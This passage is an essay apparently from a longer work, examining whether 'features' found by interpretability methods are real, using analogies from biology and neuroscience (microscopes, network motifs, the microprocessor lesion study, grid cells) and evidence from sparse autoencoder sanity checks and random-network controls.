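"On the Biology of a Large Language Model", by Lindsey and colleagues, compares Claude 3.5 Haiku to a living organism. Evolution works by simple principles and produces intricate organisms, and in a similar way, a simple training algorithm designed by people produces complicated mechanisms that nobody designed. The paper likens the team's method to a microscope, features to cells, and a map of the connections between features to a neuroscientist's wiring diagram of the brain.

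Lindsey and colleagues "hypothesize" that features are the basic units of computation, which is more cautious than the 2020 claim that features are the fundamental unit. In a footnote, they warn against taking the analogy with cells too literally, because cells are well defined, whereas the notion of a feature is still fuzzy and changes as the tools improve.

This footnote is a large concession. A biologist can define a cell without mentioning microscopes, and can therefore ask whether a particular microscope has missed some cells or created the appearance of others. If the meaning of "feature" shifts with the tool, it is much harder to ask whether the tool has missed some features or created the appearance of others. In its summary for the public, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Anthropic writes of an "AI microscope" and "AI biology", and acknowledges that some of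 the mechanisms it sees may be artefacts of its tools.

### Can unplanned systems have intelligible parts?

The most basic argument behind these comparisons is that a process without a designer can produce orderly structure. The systems biologist Uri Alon drew attention in *Biological Networks* (2003) to principles of "good engineering" in biochemical circuits that evolved by random tinkering.

In a motif called the feedforward loop, for example, gene X activates gene Y, and gene Z turns on only when X and Y are both active. A brief signal to X ends before enough of Y's protein has built up, so Z stays off. A lasting signal turns Z on after a delay, and Z turns off as soon as the signal stops. The loop therefore filters out brief signals. In living *E. coli* bacteria, biologists measured a delay of about 20 minutes in the genes for using the sugar arabinose, which is about as long as the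 misleading signals the bacterium meets in nature. So an unplanned system can contain a part whose function people can understand and test.

However, *Evolution of Modularity*, a forum post based on a chapter of Alon's textbook, points out that simulated evolution usually produces messy designs. Nadav Kashtan and Alon evolved logic circuits on a computer, and the circuits were highly non-modular as long as the goal stayed the same. When they changed the goal every 20 generations, keeping its sub-goals but combining them differently, modular circuits evolved and reached a given level of performance much faster.

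Parter, Kashtan and Alon (2007), in *Environmental variability and modularity of bacterial metabolic networks*, looked for the same effect in nature. They drew the chemical reactions of 117 species of bacteria as graphs and scored each graph by

Qₘ = (Q_real − Q_rand) / (Q_max − Q_rand).

Here Q measures how much more often connections fall within clusters than expected by chance. Q_real is its value for the bacterium, Q_rand its average over randomised versions of the graph, and Q_max its upper limit. A score of 0 means the graph is no more modular than a random one. Species from more variable habitats tended to have higher scores, with a correlation of 0.63. The correlation was 0.59 when the team compared reduced networks of equal size, but only 0.24 when they corrected for size statistically. *Does Habitat Variability Really Promote Metabolic Network Modularity?* later questioned the link.

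Two related bacteria illustrate what may be going on. *E. coli*, which moves between its host and the outside world, keeps the pathways for making histidine and purines separate. *Buchnera*, which lives inside aphids and always has to make histidine for them, has partly merged the two, and many of its genes serve both purposes. Those genes resemble polysemantic neurons more than parts with a single function. The ribosome, which builds the cell's proteins, is another awkward case. *Evolution of Modularity* notes that its task hardly ever varies and that most of its pieces have no obvious function of their own.

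*The evolutionary origins of modularity* (2012) reports that simulated evolution also produced modular networks in an unchanging environment when connections were penalised. These networks were about as modular as the most modular ones evolved under changing goals. Another group reproduced the main result while optimising computer chip designs.

Whether an unplanned system divides into distinct parts seems to depend on the pressures that shaped it, and it is unclear which of these pressures operate when a network trains. A language model's basic training has one fixed goal, predicting the next piece of text, although different texts call for different combinations of the same skills. The biological evidence makes it reasonable to search a network for parts, but doesn't show that the search will succeed. Finding modules would also not amount to finding features, because a module in the biological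 studies is a cluster of densely connected nodes, whereas a feature is usually a direction within a layer.

A pattern can also recur in a network without having a function. Biologists call a pattern a motif if it is more common in a real network than in random ones, so the result depends on which random networks they choose. According to *On the origin of distribution patterns of motifs in biological networks*, several supposed motifs are not significantly more common in real networks than in suitably matched random graphs, and frequency is in any case no evidence about whether an individual instance does anything. *An evolutionary and functional assessment of regulatory network motifs* compared species and found that genes in motifs occur together in much the same way as genes in ordinary patterns. In the few pathways it examined closely, the major steps of signal processing took place outside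 the motifs. *In Search of the Biological Significance of Modular Structures in Protein Networks* points out that random duplication and mutation of genes could produce motifs as a by-product, although it also maintains that cells organise their functions in modules.

None of this undermines the arabinose result, which came from measuring a particular loop in living cells. For neural networks, it means that a recurring pattern is a good place to look, but researchers still have to test each circuit, for example by editing its weights, as Olah and colleagues proposed.

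### Description before theory

Hooke's drawings preceded Schwann's claims by more than 170 years. Olah and colleagues used this history to answer interpretability researchers' worry that their work was too qualitative to be scientific. The discovery of cells was also qualitative, and nobody could have scored it on a benchmark. Lindsey and colleagues similarly defended their case studies by pointing to descriptive science's role in conceptual breakthroughs in biology.

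This is a good defence of a research strategy, but it isn't evidence that features exist. Phrenologists also spent decades cataloguing the bumps on people's skulls, and their work produced no science of character. Making claims that could turn out to be wrong, the other half of the essay's proposal, protects a descriptive science from this kind of failure. It also matters which examples researchers describe. Lindsey and colleagues obtained satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they acknowledge that their published examples are a biased sample.

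### New instruments and new objects

The microscope revealed cells that nobody had suspected, and Lindsey and colleagues hope their tools will do the same for networks. They aim to look at a model "with as few assumptions as possible" and perhaps be surprised, rather than test hypotheses chosen in advance. Among the surprises that followed, Anthropic reports that the team set out to show that Claude does not plan its rhymes, but found that it does.

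A surprise of this kind is evidence that the researchers did not simply read their own expectations into the model. It is weaker evidence that the finding is not an artefact of the tool, since artefacts can be surprising too. Instruments have misled careful observers before. The astronomer Percival Lowell mapped a network of nonexistent canals on Mars using a good telescope.

Lindsey and colleagues write that a microscope's usefulness ultimately depends on the discoveries it leads to, and they want their own method judged the same way. But we need some reason to trust an instrument before we can count what it shows as a discovery. Early microscopists could check a lens by looking at a flea, which they could also see, less clearly, with the naked eye. The closest equivalents in interpretability are testing a tool on a network whose features are known, or checking its findings by intervening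 in the original model. A tool that has passed such checks can provide evidence that a feature exists, but until then the analogy with the microscope is mainly a reason to build tools.

### Similar pressures, similar parts

The argument from convergence bears most directly on whether features exist. If networks with different designs, trained separately, all develop curve detectors, the detectors are unlikely to be an accident of one network or of how one team chose to describe it. Olah and colleagues showed examples of curve detectors from AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50. They also found high-low frequency detectors in all four networks. These respond to fine detail on one side and coarse patterns on the other, and seem to help find the edge of an object against a blurred background. They are in some ways stronger evidence than the curve detectors, because the researchers had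 not expected them and were at first confused by them.

According to the essay, to establish universality researchers would need to characterise the features in each network and then show that the same pattern of weights connects them over several layers, which nobody on the team had yet done. Similar activity would not be enough, since a detector for fur texture and a detector for dog bodies would respond to many of the same photographs. Olah and colleagues thought the evidence would be even stronger if neuroscientists found a feature in brains that had first been discovered in artificial networks. Some neuroscientists had suggested high-low frequency detectors as a candidate.

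Biology adds little to this argument. Bats and dolphins evolved echolocation independently, which makes convergence among networks less surprising, but only comparing networks can establish that they converge. The result of that comparison would be equally strong evidence without the biological example.

Universality also affects which research is worth doing. If it holds in its strongest form, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of visual features and reuse it across models. If it is mostly false, Olah and colleagues wrote, researchers would have to focus on a few models of particular importance to society and "hope they stop changing every year".

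## Where do the biological analogies fail?

A membrane surrounds every cell, so a biologist can see where one cell ends and the next begins without knowing what either does. A feature, if it is a direction, has no such boundary. Every direction in a layer can draw on the same neurons, and turning a direction by a fraction of a degree gives a different direction that behaves almost identically. Biologists can also keep many kinds of cell alive in a dish outside the body, but a direction can't be studied alone because it is only a list of numbers without the layers that use it.

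An artificial neuron has its own weights and activation function, which separate it from other neurons about as clearly as a membrane separates a cell from its neighbours. The comparison with cells therefore suits the curve detectors, which are individual neurons, fairly well, but it suits the Texas feature much less.

### Wiring and history

Researchers can map a brain's anatomy before they know what any part is for. Long nerve fibres take up space, use energy and delay signals, so neurons that work together tend to be close together. Distance between neurons has no such effects in a transformer. The neurons in a layer have an order only because a computer has to store them in one, and shuffling them along with their weights wouldn't change the output. In the residual stream, the coordinate axes themselves are arbitrary, not just their order.

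One biological reason for expecting a network to have parts is weaker for artificial networks. In the simulations where evolution produced modules under a fixed goal, a penalty on connections drove the result. Many developers penalise large weights during training, which mildly discourages needless connections. But this penalty doesn't depend on the distance between neurons, so it doesn't push related neurons to form a region.

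Evolution also selects among many organisms, which pass on genes rather than finished bodies, whereas gradient descent, the usual training method, adjusts all the weights of a single network at once. Both make small changes to what is already there, so both can leave relics. People still get goose bumps although they have lost the fur that goose bumps once raised, and a network might keep a component that was useful early in training but does little now. For this sort of reason, Naomi Saphra argues in the essay *Interpretability Creationism* that explanations should include training. An analyst can still find a relic, but will give it the wrong role by assuming that every component serves the finished network. Researchers can at least save a copy of a network at any stage of training, whereas biologists have to reconstruct the past from fossils and living relatives.

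### What is easier in a network

Olah's *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021) lists other ways in which networks are easier to study than brains. A researcher can record how every neuron responds to millions of images, with no noise, and record more the next day. A network's weights show how strong each connection is and whether it excites or inhibits, which even a complete wiring diagram of a brain would leave out. Researchers can also delete any neuron, fix it at any value or edit a single weight. In one experiment that Olah cites, ablating neurons in an image generator removed the trees or windows from its pictures. In another, ablation left a game-playing agent unable to detect one kind of enemy but kept its other skills intact.

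Image classifiers such as InceptionV1 also reuse the same weights at every position in the image, so explaining one neuron explains all its copies. Olah compares the roughly 150 million neurons in V1, the first visual area of the human cortex, with about 1,000 distinct neurons in the early layers of InceptionV1. Large language models also reuse their weights across positions, but they have far more distinct neurons, too many to inspect by hand.

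Finally, everyone can study the same network if its developer publishes the weights. Anyone who doubts that unit 4c:447 of InceptionV1 detects cars can look at that exact unit, whereas a neuroscientist loses access to a neuron when the probe comes out or the animal dies. But Anthropic has not published the weights of Claude 3.5 Haiku, so outsiders cannot repeat the Texas experiment on the original model.

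Interpretability should progress much faster than neuroscience did if neuroscientists have struggled mainly because they can record too little. But if their methods are also at fault, complete access to a network will help less than Olah hoped.

### The radio and the microprocessor

The cell biologist Yuri Lazebnik was suspicious of his field's methods, and in *Can a biologist fix a radio?* (2002) he imagined biologists using them to repair a broken radio. They buy a supply of identical working radios, sort the parts by colour and shape, and remove them one at a time. Somebody removes a wire and the radio stops playing. The wire leads to a long extendable object, which the field names the Most Important Component. Then a student finds that some radios play without it but need a piece of graphite, which is named the Really Important Component. Researchers argue over which part matters until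 someone discovers a switch that determines which of the two a radio needs.

A repairman would presumably recognise two aerials for different wavebands. The biologists' experiments were all correct, and they might fix a radio with one burnt-out part. But they could not fix one with several badly tuned parts, because a part's appearance and connections don't show how it is tuned.

Lazebnik blamed the language of biology, in which diagrams use arrows to connect a researcher's favourite protein to everything else. An engineer's circuit diagram gives the key values of each part and lets a reader recognise familiar modules, such as an amplifier, in an unfamiliar device. Interpretability researchers have the exact values from the start but lack a vocabulary of modules, which features and circuits are meant to provide.

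Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, turned Lazebnik's joke into an experiment. They chose the MOS 6502, the processor used in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, in Atari's game console. Another team had photographed the chip under a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors connect, so Jonas and Kording could simulate it, record everything and intervene at will. The three "behaviours" they studied were the start-up sequences of Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They also knew what a good explanation would look like: the chip reads an instruction from memory, decodes it, and sends numbers from small stores called registers through circuits that do arithmetic on them.

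For the lesion study, Jonas and Kording forced one transistor at a time into its "on" state and checked whether the system still drew the first frame of each of three games. This made no difference for 1,565 transistors and stopped all three games for another 1,560. But 186 transistors were necessary for exactly one game. They belong to general-purpose circuits such as adders, and Jonas and Kording expected that the results would not carry over to other games. The transistors' causal effects are real, but a neuroscientist who saw them might wrongly conclude that some transistors are specific to Donkey Kong. Jonas and Kording thought lesions would have revealed more if the chip had been repeating one arithmetic operation, because the test would then have isolated a single function.

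Jonas and Kording next treated each transistor's switch from off to on as a nerve impulse, or spike, and compared its spike rate with the brightness of the last pixel displayed. A few transistors appeared strongly tuned to particular levels of brightness, much as some neurons in the visual cortex are tuned to edges at particular angles. Yet none of the five they displayed was directly related to the pixel's brightness. They attributed the tuning to differences between stages of the game, which probably changed both the picture and the chip's activity. The clocks in the photographs that excited neuron 3b:379 posed the same problem.

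Studying the connections was more successful. The two had earlier applied an algorithm for finding cell types in wiring diagrams to the area around three registers. It separated transistors that store information from others that mostly invert signals or control the registers' access to a shared data line. These are real differences in role, but the chip has only one physical type of transistor, so anyone who took the groups for cell types would be wrong about what distinguished them. The groups also did not explain how the chip carries out an instruction.

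The analysis most like a sparse autoencoder was non-negative matrix factorisation. It approximates the full record of activity, X, by a product of two smaller tables,

X ≈ WH.

The method produces two tables, neither of which may contain negative numbers. One gives the strength of a few components at each moment, and the other gives each transistor's share in each component. Jonas and Kording chose six components by hand because that number gave the most interpretable results. Two of them closely followed the chip's clock signals, and another followed the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. The method therefore recovered variables that the chip really uses, but they explain little about how it processes information. A sparse autoencoder could fail in the same way, by producing latents that are real and correctly labelled but together don't explain how the network works.

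### Is a chip a fair substitute for a brain?

When Jonas presented the work at a workshop, some neuroscientists loved it and others accused him of attacking a straw man. In Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*, the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski called the comparison "provocative, but misleading". Brains respond variably, have spare circuits that take over when others fail, and rewire themselves as they learn. A chip can run many programs on the same hardware, but Sejnowski argued that in a brain the software is the hardware. Brains also evolved, unlike the chip, which a small team designed.

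Like the chip, a trained network is usually a repeatable calculation whose connections stay fixed while researchers study it. But like the brain, it has no program separate from its connections, it often has backup components, and nobody designed its parts.

*Can a Neuroscientist Understand an LLM?*, an essay by a neuroscientist, argues that on this question neural networks' resemblance to brains matters more than their resemblance to computers. Engineers insulate the levels of a computer from one another so that someone designing a transistor can ignore the games it will run. Correlating transistors with the picture on the screen is therefore close to pointless. Brains and neural networks improve only through gradual changes to their connections, guided by how well the whole system performs. The essay suggests that this ties their parts more closely to things in the outside world. That would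 explain why neuroscientists have found neurons that respond to the actress Jennifer Aniston, and why probing works better on language models than on chips.

The essay offers this explanation as a guess. Some of its evidence is circular, since it counts the interpretable units that researchers have reported in networks, and sceptics doubt those reports. Better evidence comes from cases where researchers changed a network's behaviour as they had predicted, because those results don't depend on how meaningful a unit looks. Even so, the essay concedes that nobody can explain a brain or a language model as clearly as a mechanic can explain how turning a key starts an engine.

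Jonas and Kording agreed that we should be sceptical about generalising from chips to brains, but asked why anyone should trust a method on a brain if it fails on something much simpler. Perhaps the method needs a system shaped by learning, but then its users should show that it works on such a system whose internal structure is known. Until they do, the chip is a reason to be cautious about results that look right, because its tuning curves, rhythms and correlations looked surprisingly like those of real brains.

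Neuroscientists have mapped every neuron and connection in the worm *C. elegans*, but *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) points out that the map was not enough to explain how the worm's nervous system produces its behaviour. An artificial network's weights contain more than the worm's map, but they are still a description at the lowest level, and researchers still have to find the higher-level account.

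Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024), in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, think many interpretability studies stop too early, treating the location of a component that affects a behaviour as an explanation without identifying what operation the component performs. In one case, researchers located layers of a language model that carried factual information, but later work found that locating these layers did not guarantee that editing them would change a fact as intended. Vilas and colleagues suggest that the researchers may have misidentified what the layers do.

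They also doubt that anyone can study a model without prior theories. Researchers who work up from the smallest parts still have to choose which parts to record, which inputs to use and what to count as a response. Jonas and Kording made the related point that they could have looked for an adder in the chip if they had known that processors contain them.

### From single cells to populations

Neuroscientists also changed what they looked for. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) describe how early researchers found neurons that respond to a bar at a certain angle, or to a face, and hoped such cells would explain how brains represent objects. Researchers later turned their attention to population codes, in which many cells carry information jointly.

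An idealised example shows the difference. Suppose that four neurons prefer arm movements to the right, upwards, to the left and downwards. Each fires in proportion to the cosine of the angle between the movement and its preferred direction, and stays silent if the cosine is negative. When the arm moves at 30 degrees above horizontal, the "right" neuron fires at 0.87 of its maximum and the "up" neuron at 0.5. Adding up the preferred directions, each weighted by its neuron's firing, gives

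0.87 × (1, 0) + 0.5 × (0, 1) = (0.87, 0.5),

which points at 30 degrees. No neuron stands for 30 degrees, but the group encodes it exactly. Someone who labelled the first neuron "rightward movement" would have a reasonable description of that neuron and would miss how the group represents direction.

Real neural populations can be harder to interpret. Hu and colleagues report that researchers could still decode the details of a task from the prefrontal cortex after excluding the neurons that were individually selective for them. Many neurons there respond to mixtures of variables, which resembles polysemanticity. In artificial networks, the DeepMind team that deleted neurons one by one similarly found that a neuron's selectivity was a poor guide to its importance. But single neurons are sometimes the right unit. Hu and colleagues also cite work on vision networks in which changing the activity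 of individual interpretable neurons changed the output.

Interpretability researchers have moved partway towards studying populations of neurons, since a direction is a weighted combination of neurons. Neuroscientists went further and asked how a population's activity is arranged and how it changes over time. On that approach, the ten curve detectors could be a larger version of the four-neuron example, jointly encoding orientation. An angle that falls between two detectors' preferred orientations would not necessarily be a missing feature, because neighbouring detectors could encode it together.

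### When silencing a part misleads

In a densely connected system, a part can have a large effect on a behaviour without helping to produce it. The clearest demonstration comes from the zebra finch, a songbird. A region of its brain called Nif sends signals to another, HVC, which neuroscientists believe generates the timing of the song. In *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations* (2015), Otchy, Wolff and colleagues injected a drug that silences neurons into the Nif of five birds. The birds typically sang within 20 minutes, but their songs had degraded into something like the babbling of young birds. On its own, this result would suggest that Nif helps to produce the song.

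The team also permanently destroyed Nif in five birds. When these birds began to sing again two days later, their songs were much the same as before. They had not practised in the meantime, so relearning could not explain the recovery.

To see what happened in the gap, the team recorded from HVC while destroying Nif on one side of the brain. In the four birds where the operation succeeded, HVC's background activity dropped sharply and then recovered over several hours, and the song was back to normal by the second day. HVC's activity changed more in birds with greater damage to Nif. So HVC can evidently produce the song without Nif, but not immediately after losing its input. Otchy and colleagues found the same pattern in rats that had learned to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart. Silencing the motor cortex disrupted the skill, but rats could still perform it days after the researchers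 destroyed their motor cortex.

Ablation in a neural network is more like the drug than the permanent lesion, because the weights stay fixed and later layers cannot adjust to the missing input. Those layers may fail because their input is unlike any that occurred in training, even if the missing component did none of the computation itself. Ablating a component and then training the network a little further would be closer to the permanent lesion, but it would reintroduce the possibility of relearning, which Otchy and colleagues took care to exclude.

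An ablation can make a component look more important than it is, but it can also make it look less important if other components compensate for the loss. Two regions of the primate brain can each trigger rapid eye movements, and *Methods matter*, a review of lesion techniques, explains that destroying either one causes only a temporary deficit because the other can take over. Something similar happens in language models within a single run. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that when researchers ablate attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between positions in the text, later components partly make up for the loss, by an amount that varies with the input.

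### The grid cells that modellers built in

Comparing networks directly with brains can lead to a different kind of mistake. Grid cells are neurons in the mammalian brain that fire when an animal reaches any corner of an imaginary triangular lattice covering the floor. They seem to help with path integration, which means tracking one's position by adding up one's movements, as a person does when crossing a dark room. Several teams trained networks on path integration and reported that units resembling grid cells emerged. This looked like strong evidence that the task itself produces grid-like units in both brains and networks.

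In *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022), Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete tested how often networks trained to track position develop grid-like activity. They trained more than 11,000 networks in a simulated square arena 2.2 metres wide, varying the architecture, the activation function, the training method and how the network reported its position. They counted a network as having learned the task if its error was under 10 centimetres, and as possibly having grid cells if even one unit scored above a threshold for grid-like firing. According to the McGovern Institute's *Study urges caution when comparing neural networks to the brain* (2022), nearly 90% of the networks learned the task, but only about 10% of those had grid-like activity. That 10% probably overestimates how common such activity is, because the team concentrated its search on settings close to those that had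 produced grid cells before.

The form of the output made the difference. When networks had to report their position as ordinary coordinates, or as a distance and an angle, no grid cells appeared. The earlier successes mostly used a set of output units that stood in for place cells, which are neurons that fire at particular locations. Each output unit had a target shaped roughly like a narrow bump minus a wider one,

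f(d) = α_E exp(−d²/2σ_E²) − α_I exp(−d²/2σ_I²),

where d is the distance from the unit's preferred location, σ_E and σ_I set the widths of the two bumps, and α_E and α_I set their heights. The result is a peak surrounded by a ring of inhibition. Real place cells have no such ring, and many respond to several locations, not just one. When the team made the output units more realistic, the networks still learned the task but the grid cells disappeared.

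Even some targets of this shape failed. Schaeffer and colleagues found that several papers described one version of the formula while their code used another, and only the version in the code reliably produced grids. In a dense search of settings also predicted by theory to succeed, one run out of 1,086 did better than the successful version, but two more runs with that run's settings and different random starting points did not. The target's width also fixed the grid's spacing, so the networks could not predict the spacing in a real brain. Almost every network had grids of a single spacing, whereas the brain has several sets of grid cells, with spacings that grow by a factor of about 1.4 from one set to the next.

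These results do not rule out a link between path integration and grid cells. Schaeffer and colleagues note that another group obtained grid-like units from simpler targets by adding a constraint. Schaeffer and colleagues also propose additions to the training objective that might produce grid cells more reliably. However, in a 2023 follow-up, *Testing Assumptions Underlying a Unified Theory for the Origin of Grid Cells*, Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues concluded that grid cells in brains probably have a different origin from those in trained networks.

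The units did fire in a grid-like pattern, so they were not artefacts of an interpretability tool, but the explanation of why they were there was wrong. Anyone who argues from similar features in different networks, or in networks and brains, has to check that the similarity didn't come from choices made by people who knew what they hoped to find. Kenneth Harris, a neuroscientist at University College London who was not involved in the study, distinguished predicting a result from reproducing a known one, which is less surprising in a model with many parameters. By that standard, high-low frequency detectors would be better evidence than grid cells if neuroscientists confirmed the detectors in brains, because researchers found them in artificial networks first.

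### The unit of explanation as a hypothesis

Hu and colleagues draw on the history of population coding, the zebra finch experiments and the evidence of compensation after ablation, among other cases, to propose rules for inferring mechanisms. They number them from zero, because the first applies to all the others:

- Principle 0: What researchers infer depends on how they measure. Activation patching, for example, can give different results depending on how they alter the input and score the output.
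- Principle 1: The object that is supposed to do the explaining, such as a neuron, a feature or a circuit, is a hypothesis.
- Principle 2: Information that a researcher can decode from a network may play no part in its computation.
- Principle 3: Showing that a component has an effect does not show what operation it performs.
- Principle 4: Knowing what each component does still leaves open how the components depend on one another.
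- Principle 5: Researchers should look for what stays the same across conditions and then reconsider whether they chose the right object.

An experiment on mice illustrates the fourth principle. While a mouse waits to make a movement, activity on both sides of its motor cortex predicts which movement it will make. Each side might maintain this activity alone, both might hold a copy, or each might depend on the other. When researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity was disrupted but soon returned to the right pattern. When they silenced both, the activity did not recover before the waiting period ended. Either side could therefore preserve the plan and restore it in the other, which silencing one side alone could not have established.

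Hu and colleagues derive their principles from past cases and do not test them on a new one, so it is not yet clear how much they would improve interpretability research. The first principle bears most directly on whether features are real. Researchers tend to assume that a network is organised at whatever level their method gave good results. For instance, someone who trains a sparse autoencoder gets latents and may conclude that the model computes with separate directions. Hu and colleagues recommend also checking the levels above and below. When a single neuron looks selective, they suggest asking whether the rest of the population can do the computation without it, and when a pattern across the population looks important, whether a few neurons are enough to produce the behaviour.

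For the curve detectors, that would mean silencing all ten neurons and testing whether the next layer can still distinguish orientations using the rest of layer 3b. If it can, the ten neurons are not the whole mechanism. A researcher could also activate one detector while holding its neighbours at zero, a combination that real curves rarely produce. If the circle detectors in the next layer responded normally to each neuron on its own, that would suggest that the single neuron is the unit. If they responded normally only when neighbouring detectors were active in the right proportions, the unit would more likely be the family.

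## Do feature-finding methods report structure the model lacks?

Most features that researchers now report in language models are latents of a sparse autoencoder, not neurons like the curve detectors. A latent might correspond to something the model computes with, but it might also reflect a regularity in the text that the model merely passes along, or be a by-product of the autoencoder's training.

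### How a sparse autoencoder works

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied a small transformer with a single layer of 512 neurons. They ran it on a large body of text and recorded the layer's activations about 8 billion times, each time as a vector with one number per neuron. They then trained autoencoders to rebuild these vectors.

The first half of an autoencoder, the encoder, computes how active each latent is:

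f = ReLU(Wₑ(x − b_d) + bₑ)

The main autoencoder had 4,096 latents. Each one works like an ordinary ReLU neuron. The second half, the decoder, turns these activities back into a vector of 512 numbers:

x̂ = W_d f + b_d

Each column of W_d is the direction of one latent. The rebuilt vector x̂ is a sum of these directions, each multiplied by the activity of its latent, plus a constant vector b_d. Training adjusts all the weights and biases to reduce the average of

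‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ).

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on activity, and the researcher chooses its strength, λ. Without the penalty, 4,096 latents could reconstruct 512 numbers perfectly in countless ways. All the directions have length 1, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty just by shrinking the activities and lengthening the directions to compensate.

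Several newer designs limit activity directly. TopK keeps the k most active latents for each input and sets the rest to zero. BatchTopK applies its limit to a whole batch of inputs, so one input can use more latents than another. JumpReLU gives each latent a learned threshold and sets any activity below it to zero.

The latents have no labels, so researchers usually give a language model passages that strongly activate a latent and ask it for a short description. A second model then uses only that description to predict which new passages activate the latent. The accuracy of these predictions is called an automated interpretability score. It measures how well the description fits the latent's inputs, but not what the rest of the network does with the latent's direction.

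### What the design assumes

The decoder can only add directions together, so the method assumes that features combine linearly. The penalty assumes that few features are active at once. The researcher also fixes the number of latents in advance, which affects what the latents mean. Bricken and colleagues found one latent for base64, a way of writing data as text, when they used 512 latents, and three when they used 4,096. They kept the encoder simple because they worried that a more powerful method could recover information that the model itself cannot use.

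The form of the encoder also affects which concepts its latents can isolate. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) worked out in *Projecting Assumptions* which activations each design's latents can respond to. A ReLU or JumpReLU latent responds to everything on one side of a flat boundary. Suppose that three concepts lie along a single direction, at distances 1, 2 and 3 from the origin. A single boundary can isolate the concept at 1 or the concept at 3, but not the concept at 2. TopK latents compete with one another, which allows more flexible regions, but the design separates concepts by angle and activates the same number of latents for every input, however complicated the concept.

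Hindupur and colleagues tested this on artificial clusters of points, each standing for a concept. They scored latents by F1, which is 1 if a latent responds to every example of a concept and to nothing else. ReLU and JumpReLU latents reached 1 for a cluster that a flat boundary could separate, but no more than 0.5 for a cluster that no flat boundary could separate. Another test used five clusters with different numbers of dimensions, from 6 to 126. TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when k was larger than the cluster's number of dimensions.

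They also built an alternative, SpaDE, whose latents respond to how close an activation is to a stored point. It scored 1 on both kinds of cluster. It also did well on activations from the image model DINOv2, where some latents perfectly matched a class of photograph, such as petrol pumps. But people chose those classes, so a perfect match doesn't show that DINOv2 computes with them. SpaDE also assumes that concepts are separated by distance, and in one test it split a single cluster in two.

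*What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* (2025), the team's article for a wider audience, claims that a latent will never activate for a concept that breaks its design's assumptions. The team's experiments support a weaker claim, because the ReLU latents did respond to the awkward cluster, though they also responded to its neighbours. Two latents with boundaries at 1.5 and 2.5 would together identify the concept at distance 2, because only the first would be active. So a mismatched autoencoder may still carry the information, but a researcher who labels latents one at a time will probably miss the concept. The absence of a latent is therefore poor evidence that the model lacks a feature.

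### Recovering features that researchers put there

If the assumptions hold, an autoencoder should find the right features. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested this with synthetic data in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each data point by adding an average of 20 of them in varying amounts. They then trained four designs of autoencoder, giving each the correct number of latents and average number of active latents, which researchers don't know for a real model.

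They measured reconstruction by explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect copy and 0 for an autoencoder that always returns the average. They measured recovery by comparing each true direction with the closest latent, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

When all the features were equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka (which arranges its latents in a hierarchy) explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 true directions had a latent with a similarity above 0.8. TopK recovered 99.9% of the directions, so the data contained enough information to find the features.

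In a more realistic version, some features were thousands of times more common than others. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features, while the other three recovered only 7–9%, nearly all of them very common. Explained variance evidently isn't enough to tell a fairly good dictionary from a bad one. Part of the reason is that the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all feature activity at the frequencies used in this experiment, so an autoencoder can reconstruct much of the data while missing nearly all the other features.

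The three weaker autoencoders each had 3,200 latents but recovered fewer than 300 features, so most of their latents must have been inactive, near-copies of one another, or directions that closely matched no feature. In the last case, the method reports structure that isn't there, even when every assumption about linearity, sparsity and dictionary size is correct.

It is uncertain how much this result applies to real models. Earlier tests on invented data went much better, but Korznikov and colleagues point out that those tests typically used only about twice as many features as dimensions, while this one used 32 times as many. The features in this test also occurred independently, unlike the concepts in real text. On a separate benchmark with correlated features, TopK again did best. The other designs explained 77–89% of the variance, but the average similarity between a true feature and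 its closest latent was only 0.31 to 0.50.

### Networks that have learned nothing

Researchers have no list of the true features in a real model, so they need another kind of control, such as applying the whole procedure to a network with random weights.

Bricken and colleagues tried this by shuffling the weights within each matrix of their one-layer model. The autoencoder then produced many latents for single words or symbols, such as "span", "file" or a full stop. Others responded to seemingly arbitrary pieces of code or mathematical text, and the team could not find sensible interpretations for them. They concluded that training had given the model's activations a richer structure than the text alone would have given them.

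Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran a much larger comparison on Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained TopK autoencoders on five versions of each model:

- the normal trained model
- a model with every weight replaced by random noise, with the same mean and variance as the trained weights in each matrix
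- the same, but with the trained word embeddings left in place
- the model as it was before training began
- a control in which the trained model received fresh random vectors instead of embeddings, so that a word had no consistent representation from one occurrence to the next

A language model labelled 100 latents from each autoencoder. It then used only the label to judge whether highlighted words in a passage activated the latent. The score is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen correct example above a randomly chosen incorrect one, so guessing gives 0.5.

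In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control scored close to 0.5. In the smallest models, the randomised versions scored noticeably lower than the trained ones, which fits what Bricken and colleagues had found in theirs, but the gap narrowed as the models grew. A high average score therefore doesn't show that a large model has learned the labelled features, because a network with no learned features can also score highly.

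### Why random networks score well

Defenders of autoencoders can reply that a random network isn't an empty one, because it still receives real text. Most words and topics are absent from most sentences, so text is sparse before any network processes it, and random layers may leave that structure intact. Heap and colleagues show why with a simple case. Suppose that an input is a sum of a few sparse features, x = Dz, where z lists how strongly each feature is present and the columns of D are their directions. Multiplying by any weight matrix W gives

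Wx = (WD)z.

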